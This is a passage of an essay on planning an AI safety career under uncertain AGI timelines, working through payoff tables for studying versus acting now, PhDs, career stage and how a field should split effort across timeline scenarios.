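A first-year university student described a similar choice on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. One plan was to study machine learning full-time and start contributing to safety research as soon as possible. The other was to stay at university, build foundations and perhaps help the field grow. The student invented these figures to illustrate the method.

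| | AI comes early | AI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 |

If the two scenarios are equally likely, acting now is worth 3.5 and investing is worth 25. Investing is worth 48 more than acting if AI comes later, and acting is worth 5 more if it comes early, so the break-even probability of the early scenario is 48 ÷ (48 + 5) = 91%. Even at an 80% chance of the early scenario, investing is worth 10 and acting now is worth 4.4.

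The figure of 50 does most of the work. It means that five or ten years of preparation would make the student 25 times as effective as the person who had acted at once. Employers' estimates of what senior and junior staff are worth suggest something closer to five times, which would replace the 50 with 10. Early work might also deserve a weight of three for leverage, as in the calculation for the master's degree, which would replace the 5 with 15. (The weight belongs in the payoffs. Forethought keeps leverage separate from the probability of each scenario, and someone who raised p as well would count the same consideration twice.)

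The last three columns show the results if "early" means within five years. Ord gives that a 20% chance, Greenblatt 50% and Halstead 68%, each for his own milestone.

| Assumptions | Break-even probability | Ord | Greenblatt | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's figures | 91% | Invest | Invest | Invest |
| Early work counts triple | 76% | Invest | Invest | Invest |
| Investing yields 10 | 62% | Invest | Invest | Act now |
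| Both changes | 35% | Invest | Act now | Act now |

Someone who trusts Ord's forecast should invest in all four cases. Under the other forecasts, the choice depends on how much preparation increases a person's effectiveness. Two people who agree on a 50% chance of AI within five years can reasonably make opposite choices if one expects to become 25 times as effective and the other expects to become five times as effective.

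### Work that also builds career capital

Five years of research or policy work would normally teach someone a great deal, but the student's table treats acting now and building experience as opposites. In the table, the person who acts now achieves little if AI comes later, supposedly because she has used up her savings and never built deep foundations. 80,000 Hours says the trade-off is often smaller than people think, because good ways to build career capital often involve working directly on an important problem.

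Suppose investing yields 10 if AI comes later, and acting now yields 6 in that scenario instead of 2 because she learned on the job. The break-even probability then falls from 62% to 4 ÷ 9 = 44%. If early work also counts triple, it falls to 21%, almost exactly Ord's figure.

Preparation can produce useful work too. Lawsen compares a PhD to an entry-level research job and points out that Collin Burns, an AI safety researcher, was in the second year of his PhD when he published an important paper. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives a less favourable account of what students learn. Projects take months or years, and a student may see her supervisor once a week and may not learn whether her work was any good until long after finishing it. A company or non-profit usually gives more frequent feedback, although the mentor's quality matters more than the type of institution.

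If a PhD yields 2 instead of 0 when AI comes early, and direct work yields 6 instead of 2 when it comes later, the break-even probability of early AI is 4 ÷ 7 = 57%. That is close to the earlier 62%, but the choice now matters much less. At even odds, investing was worth 5 and acting 3.5 without the overlap. With it, investing is worth 6 and acting 5.5, so being 10% better at the direct job is enough to make it the better choice. This supports Lawsen's view that how well a particular PhD suits a person usually matters more than the exact forecast, at least when the two options overlap this much.

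### Revising the plan

A two-way bet also assumes that she chooses once, but in practice she can change her mind as AI develops. In the version where investing yields 10 and acting yields 5 or 2, suppose she acts now and switches to investing if AI still looks distant after two years. She then achieves 8, instead of the 10 she would have achieved by investing from the start. At even odds this plan is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5, compared with 5 for investing at once. The option to switch lowers the break-even probability from 62% to 29%.

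Someone who invests first can also switch. If she leaves her course when AI speeds up and still achieves 2 in the early scenario, the break-even probability rises to 40%. If she has only an even chance of noticing the speed-up in time, it is 33%.

Lawsen gave reasons for and against starting a PhD. It is easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one, so a person who starts can still leave if forecasts shorten. But being able to leave doesn't help her if she finds out that timelines are short only when AGI has already arrived.

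*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a 2023 post, suggests a simple way to include more than two dates. The reader writes down the probability of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, she also writes down the plan she would follow if she were certain of that date and how much the plan would reduce the risk. She then multiplies each plan's impact by the probability of its date and follows the plan with the highest result.

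This makes plans easy to compare, but it counts each plan's value only in the scenario it was designed for. With the overlapping figures above, she would invest until the probability of the early scenario reached 67%, rather than the 57% given by the full calculation, because this method ignores the 6 she would get from direct work if AI came later. The post partly deals with this by recommending that people blend plans and look for short-term projects that also prepare them for a longer career.

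One reader of the post considered a person who would have eight times as much impact if AI came late but thought it seven times as likely to come early. Planning for the late scenario then has only 14% more expected impact, and the strain of working as if her own most likely forecast were false could outweigh that gain. Another reader pointed out that regular reviews help only if the plan produces new evidence. A student may know no more about her talent for research after four years of coursework, but she could learn a lot about it from a three-month project. She would also learn something about her own payoffs, which are as uncertain as the forecasts.

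A long-term plan therefore mainly helps people choose the next step. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* says that most plans change radically long before people complete them. It recommends focusing on the next step while keeping a plan A, some alternatives as plan B, and a plan Z to fall back on if everything goes wrong.

Some steps are harder to reverse than others. A person who turns down a funded PhD place may not get another offer, and one who spends her savings on a year of independent research may have to take the first job she can get. A PhD can take three to seven years, and someone who leaves halfway may have neither the credential nor the contacts she would have made in a policy job. When two options have similar expected impact, the better one is usually the one a person could leave after a year and still have gained something useful.

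## How the answer differs by career stage and across a field

Two people who trust the same forecast can still have good reason to make different plans. A two-year degree might be sensible for a 22-year-old and a mistake for a 45-year-old who already advises a minister on AI.

### Why career stage matters

Career stage affects how fast a person's ability can still grow. In the worked example of the best year to act, waiting was worthwhile only while ability grew by more than 39% a year. Someone in her first few years of work may manage that, because a beginner can double what she achieves by learning a few basic things, but an official with 20 years' experience hardly ever will.

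Career stage also affects how much work the world loses when someone waits. If a student could do a tenth of a senior researcher's work, the world loses a tenth as much when the student spends a year studying as when the researcher takes a year off.

Todd's rule follows from these two points. He told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that younger people should usually focus on somewhat slower scenarios, while people who are established and find it harder to add to their career capital can concentrate on the short scenario.

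The rule is less clear for someone whose career capital comes from another field, because that capital may not transfer. An accountant could take over the finances of an AI safety organisation within weeks. A concert pianist of the same age would have to start near the bottom, like a student but with fewer working years ahead.

### Four people, one set of assumptions

Suppose the opportunity to influence AI is equally likely to close at the end of 2029 (the short scenario), 2034 (medium) or 2046 (long). Suppose also that, compared with the medium scenario, a year of work does three times as much good in the short one and a third as much in the long one. These are tlevin's weights from the master's degree example, applied to scenarios instead of periods.

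Work from 2027 to 2029 then helps in all three scenarios, work from 2030 to 2034 helps in two, and work from 2035 to 2046 helps only in the long one. The three periods are worth

- 3 years × (3 + 1 + 1/3) = 13
- 5 years × (1 + 1/3) = 6.7
- 12 years × 1/3 = 4

or 55%, 28% and 17% of the total. If a person achieves a, b and c units a year in the three periods, her plan scores 55a + 28b + 17c. One unit is what a new graduate achieves in a year in a junior AI safety job, so someone who stayed at that level throughout would score 100.

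These assumptions give a quick test for any period of full-time preparation. The table applies to a person who does nothing useful while she prepares and whose output would stay constant if she didn't prepare.

| Length of preparation | Lasting gain in output needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Six months | 10% |
| One year | 22% |
| Two years | 58% |
| Three years | 122% |
| Five years | 196% |

The next table compares two plans for each of four people. The outputs are guesses, roughly in line with what employers say about junior and senior staff. The scores are useful only for comparing the two plans for the same person.

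| Person and plan | 2027–29 | 2030–34 | 2035–46 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student: leaves university to work on AI | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 84 |
| First-year student: finishes her degree first | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 110 |
| Junior policy worker: takes an AI policy job | 2 | 3 | 4 | 262 |
| Junior policy worker: joins a general government fast track | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 163 |
| Hospital operations manager: moves to an AI safety organisation now | 2.6 | 4 | 4 | 323 |
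| Hospital operations manager: waits for a promotion, then moves in 2030 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 225 |
| Senior AI official: uses her position now | 8 | 8 | 8 | 800 |
| Senior AI official: takes two years out to become 20% more effective | 3.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 608 |

**The first-year student** should finish her degree, because she can do so little before she graduates. Leaving would be better if she could already do about 87% of a new graduate's work, or if she thought the short scenario had more than a 57% chance and the other two were equally likely.

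**The junior policy worker** has three years' experience and should take the AI policy job. The fast track would move her through departments that have nothing to do with AI, then give her a one in four chance of a senior AI post in 2035. She would achieve 11 units a year in that post and 3 otherwise, which averages 5. The main problem is that the fast track wastes the years that count most, so it would score slightly less than the AI policy job even if she had a 97% chance of the senior post.

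Her decision would be much closer if the government job involved AI from the start. With outputs of 1.6, 3 and 5, it would score 257, almost as much as the AI policy job. She should therefore care more about which unit she would join than about whether to work in government or a think tank.

**The hospital operations manager** is 40 and has never worked on AI. She should move now, even if it takes her six months to find a job. Waiting for the promotion would be worthwhile only if it raised her later output from 5 units a year to 7.2. This assumes her experience is useful in the new job. If it were not, she would start at about 1 unit, like a new graduate, and a one-year course that made her only 22% more effective would be worth taking first.

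**The senior official** should use the position she has. Two years away would have to make her 58% more effective to be worthwhile, and few courses or fellowships could do that for someone who already knows her field. The answer could change if her government refused to act on AI before 2030. If she could achieve only 2 units a year until then, taking the break would score slightly higher than staying, at 476 to 470.

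If a year of work did the same good in every scenario, with no extra weight for early work, the three periods would be worth 29, 32 and 39 points. All four people would still make the same choice, but the operations manager would have hardly any reason to hurry, since moving now would score 359 points and waiting would score 355.

### Whether to do a PhD

A PhD is hard to place in this scheme because it is partly training and partly a research job. Lawsen thought in 2023 that the decision depends little on timelines and much more on whether a particular PhD suits a particular person. PhDs vary widely in how much direction supervisors give and in whether students work in close groups or alone. He also thought that many people shouldn't do a PhD whatever their timelines, because it can be extremely hard emotionally as well as intellectually.

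Lawsen also rejected the idea that skipping a PhD puts someone six years ahead. People who go straight into a job often spend the first couple of years learning the basics too. Some careers require a PhD, or nearly do, so someone who skips it will end up in a different career rather than reach the same job sooner. That career may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI timelines.

Suppose a graduate can either take a research job, achieving 1.2, 2 and 3 units a year in the three periods, or do a PhD from 2027 to 2031. During the PhD she achieves 0.6 units a year for three years and 1 a year for the last two. Afterwards she achieves 3 a year until 2034 and 4 a year after that. The job scores 173 and the PhD 163. If she achieved nothing during the PhD, it would score only 118, so treating it as pure study would make the job look much better than the PhD when it is only slightly better.

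In the comments on Lawsen's post, Tristan Cook disagreed with him. Cook thought that fewer people should do PhDs as timelines shorten, which he described as raising the "personal fit bar". The table uses the example to estimate how far the bar would rise, showing how productive she would have to be on the PhD path, relative to the figures above, for it to equal the job.

| Chance of the short scenario | Productivity needed on the PhD path |
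|---|---|
| 10% | 5% lower |
| 33% | 6% higher |
| 60% | 27% higher |

A very large change in her forecast therefore moves the bar by about a third. Students differ by more than that, since someone with an absent supervisor and a badly chosen project could easily produce half as much as someone with good ones. So Lawsen is probably right that fit matters more for most people, and Cook is right that shorter timelines should change some people's decisions. In his comment, Todd agreed that moving a median forecast from 25 years away to 20 would make little difference, but thought the right amount of career capital could depend a lot on the probability of AI within ten years.

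A PhD has another disadvantage if AI arrives soon. In that case, AI will probably come from scaling up today's best models, and Lawsen notes that those models are harder to work on at a university than in a company. The student's research may therefore be less useful in the scenario where it would matter most.

Skipping a PhD has disadvantages. One commenter, jacquesthibs, avoided a PhD partly because industry pays much better, and later became an independent researcher. He found it harder to learn to do rigorous research, publish papers and meet academics, and worried that his lack of prestige would hinder some of his plans. But he valued being able to learn only the skills he needed.

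So the reason for wanting a PhD matters. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* suggests that people who mainly want skills or credibility consider direct work instead. When a career doesn't require a PhD, Lawsen thinks it looks like a mistake to do one before checking whether it's possible to get in without it. A graduate can check by applying for jobs and PhDs in the same year. If she gets a good research job, she knows she doesn't need the degree to start. If every employer turns her down, she would give up much less direct work by doing the PhD than she thought.

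### A student who could start at once

A few first-year students can already do useful research. Suppose one of them could achieve 0.8 units a year if she left university now, then 1.5 from 2030 and 3 from 2035. Leaving would score 137, compared with 110 for finishing her degree. She would lose less than most students by leaving, because an employer impressed by her work at 19 is unlikely to care much whether she has a degree at 25.

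Students can easily misjudge whether they belong in this group. A paid job offer from an organisation that knows their work is much better evidence than their own opinion. A student without such an offer can do a summer research project and see whether anyone uses the result.

She may not have to choose between the two plans. If the ordinary first-year student stayed at university and also achieved 0.2 units a year in summers and spare time, her score would rise from 110 to 121. That gain is small, but she would give up almost nothing for it. A student with an offer could also ask her university for a year's leave. If the job went badly, she would graduate a year late, which is a much smaller loss than having no degree if AI takes 20 years.

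### Experienced people from other fields

Mid-career people may not need a new degree to work on AI, though they often assume they do. Todd told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues had asked organisations they consider impactful about their biggest shortages, and many named operations, such as management, accounting and hiring. He also described communications as a huge bottleneck. People can learn these skills in almost any industry, and Todd thinks outsiders can move into such roles as quickly as into policy.

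Suppose a former weapons inspector wants to help countries check each other's AI development. She could spend four months reading and talking to specialists, or take a two-year master's degree. On the same assumptions as before, the four months would be better if they made her more than about two-thirds as effective as the degree would. They probably would, because she already knows how inspectors gain access to a site and what governments try to hide, and the degree would add only technical knowledge.

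Her main risk is assuming that AI works like the weapons she knows. A missile is in one place, but someone can copy an AI model to another country in a few hours. She could reduce this risk by working alongside a technical specialist from the start, which would also be quicker than becoming one.

A successful person may have good reasons not to switch to working on AI. When Todd and his colleagues published their call to work on AI, around 2016, he didn't follow it. He thought building the effective altruism community suited his skills better, and that its members could switch to whichever problem turned out to be most pressing. As timelines shortened, he came to think the case for direct work on AI was getting stronger, and he has moved into it over the last few years. He says he almost wishes he had done so earlier. His decision in 2016 was reasonable given how uncertain AI's progress looked,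 but people who build flexible resources need to decide when to start using them.

### How to divide the people in a field

If everyone followed the same calculation, the whole field might plan for the same year. That would be a mistake even if the calculation were right, because each extra person working on one scenario adds less than the person before.

With logarithmic returns, the best division gives each scenario a share of people proportional to its probability times its leverage. Let pᵢ be the probability of scenario i, Lᵢ its leverage and xᵢ the number of people who plan for it. The total expected benefit is the sum of pᵢ × Lᵢ × ln xᵢ over all the scenarios, so one more person in scenario i adds pᵢ × Lᵢ ÷ xᵢ. Moving people to scenarios where they would add more raises the total until pᵢ × Lᵢ ÷ xᵢ is the same everywhere, which makes xᵢ proportional to pᵢ × Lᵢ.

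If the short, medium and long scenarios were equally likely and had leverage of 3, 1 and 1/3, about 69% of people in the field would plan for the short scenario, 23% for the medium one and 8% for the long one.

Todd suggested something similar in his comment on Lawsen's post, dated 31 March 2023. He imagined that AI was equally likely to arrive within ten years, after a medium period or later still. He thought it might then be best for roughly 70% of people to focus on the earliest scenario and 15% on each of the others. Since the probabilities are equal, this implies that work has about 4.7 times as much leverage in the earliest scenario as in each of the others (70 ÷ 15).

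Todd's earliest scenario ran until 2033, so it included part of what he now calls the medium scenario. His 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the field should work as if AI will arrive before 2030.

The division doesn't have to be exact. The table shows how much the field would lose under other divisions, assuming that 69%, 23% and 8% is ideal. A loss of 10% means the field achieves as much as an ideally divided field with 10% fewer people.

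| Short, medium and long | Loss |
|---|---|
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 4% |
| 85%, 12%, 3% | 8% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 18% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 27% |

The field can therefore be quite far from the ideal without losing much, unless it ignores leverage altogether or has almost nobody working on one of the scenarios.

People also differ in what they can offer, so nobody has to divide their time in these proportions. Suppose a senior researcher would achieve 6 units by planning for the short scenario and 7 by planning for the medium one, while a student would achieve 1 by planning for the short scenario and 3 by planning for the medium one. If the researcher plans for the short scenario and six students plan for the medium one, they achieve 6 units in the short scenario and 18 in the medium one. If they swap, they still achieve 6 in the short scenario but only 7 in the medium one. So Todd's advice for people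 at different stages is also a good way to divide a field.

Lawsen doubts that it usually makes sense to start by deciding what fraction of a community should do what. Nobody has the authority to assign people to scenarios, and a central planner would know little about each person's fit. But when two options suit a person equally well, she can still use this reasoning and choose the one fewer people are working on.

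### People who have not joined yet

These shares cover only people working now. If AI takes longer to arrive, many others will have time to join, and that changes the best division.

Suppose the three scenarios are equally likely and have equal leverage. The field has 1,000 people now. Newcomers will arrive too late to help in the short scenario, but they will add the equivalent of 500 people in the medium one and 2,000 in the long one. Newcomers alone will give the long scenario more people than either of the others, so none of today's people should plan for it now. The best division puts 750 of them in the short scenario and 250 in the medium one, which gives both scenarios a total of 750.

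In this example, 75% of the field should plan for the short scenario even though work in that scenario has no extra leverage. Someone who reasons this way shouldn't also give early work extra weight for being neglected, because that would count the same advantage twice.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this argument formally. He compared a "soon" problem, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, with a "later" problem, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. Many people could work on the later problem, but only those already aware of the danger could work on the soon one.

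In his first model, work today doesn't affect how much other people do later, so the value of work on the soon problem relative to the later one is the product of three ratios: how likely the two problems are, how relevant today's work is to each, and how much work each will receive in total. The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, were that the soon problem was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work. On these estimates, work on the soon problem was 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable.

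But someone has to recruit and train newcomers, and early research gives them something to build on. Cotton-Barratt's second model therefore assumes that the work on each problem grows exponentially, and that anyone who increases the total so far by 1% also makes it 1% larger at every later date. An extra year of work then matters most on the problem where people have done the least. The median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much work so far as the soon problem, which makes work on the soon problem worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on the later one.

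Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth was between them. He concluded that neither problem was vastly more important than the other, and that work on the later one was useful mainly because it attracted more people.

The estimates varied so much that the exact results mean little. Work on the soon problem would be worth 0.12 times as much as work on the later one if every answer in the first model were the lowest that anyone gave, and 153 times as much if every answer were the highest. The probabilities have also changed. Cotton-Barratt's soon problem covered the years up to 2035, and the straight-line version of Ord's current forecast puts the chance of transformative AI by the end of that year at 37%.

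### What to do early and what to do late

People who plan for the same scenario also have to decide what order to do things in. In a 2014 essay, Ord suggested a sequence based on how the value of each kind of work changes over time.

Setting a field's direction and building people's abilities come first, and most research on specific dangers comes later. Ord counted only lasting improvements in ability that need little upkeep. A degree in statistics may qualify, but a close relationship with one minister probably doesn't.

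An important exception is research that has to be done in sequence, which some people may have to start well in advance. Ord was less certain of this consideration than of the others, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

Ord expected the best career advice to change over the following decades. People who wanted to reduce the risk from AI might first build a movement or help set its course, then gather flexible resources, and finally do specialist technical work. The year 2026 is halfway between that essay and 2038, Ord's current median estimate for when transformative AI will arrive. On his schedule, a student could still reasonably gather resources, but if almost everyone in the field did so, the technical work would start too late.

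Cotton-Barratt accepted most of this but thought that uncertainty about when AI would arrive was a reason to do more specific research early. If AI might arrive before the final stage of the plan, some people should already be working as though they had reached that stage.

### Is the field too focused on the short scenario?

Ord thinks the AI safety community may now have gone too far in the other direction. In his essay for Forethought, he says people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early AI, and may even be betting on it. He thinks they are probably underrating work that takes five or more years to produce results.

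Ord gives examples to show that slow projects can have very large results. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples don't show how often slow projects do this well, because most new organisations and research fields stay small and Ord would have had no reason to mention those.

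In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord estimates that the risk of finishing too late could cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or perhaps by half. He thinks this is easy to accept if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. That is true, but lower leverage later would reduce the value further. If a project loses half its value to the risk of being late and later work does a third as much good, it keeps only a sixth of its value. It would still be worth choosing if it would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternative, but not if it would have only four times.

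Ord would rather people specialise than each hedge, as long as someone is preparing for each plausible date of AI's arrival. He thinks those who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to an influential position over a decade shouldn't give it up just because AI might come first.

On Multiplier, tlevin was less worried about the present balance. The calculation there gave early work the largest share and split the total into 44% for the years before 2029 and 56% for the years after. After doing it, tlevin wasn't sure the field's actual distribution was especially far from that result.

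Neither of them had figures on how people in the field divide their time, and Ord acknowledges that this is hard to know. He sees many more public appeals for short-term work than for long-term work, but appeals are a poor guide to what people do. A survey could settle much of the disagreement by asking staff at AI safety organisations in which year they expect their current project to matter most. If 85% named a year before 2030, the field would be close enough to the ideal division above that moving people would gain little. If 98% did, students and founders with good long-term plans would have a much stronger case for pursuing them.

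Fear of looking foolish could distort the division in either direction. Cotton-Barratt points out that it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years preparing for early AI when those years will very likely look wasted afterwards. Ord describes the opposite worry, that a person will spend years on a long project and then AI will make it obsolete. In both cases, the person may have made the right decision and been unlucky.

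A person can learn more from how the people around her divide their work between early and later AI than from the average across the field. Forethought's note on leverage lists projects that suit early AI, including detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques. Outreach to students, support for politicians in junior offices and a stronger AI safety community in China are worth more if AI takes longer. At an organisation where everyone is preparing for AI to arrive by 2028, one more person might add most by starting one of those slower projects.

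Ord thinks governments have the opposite problem, because they pay too little attention to the possibility that AI will arrive very soon. He compares them to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. An official whose ministry has only a ten-year AI strategy could probably do the most good by writing a plan for AI arriving next year, even if she thinks a later date is more likely.
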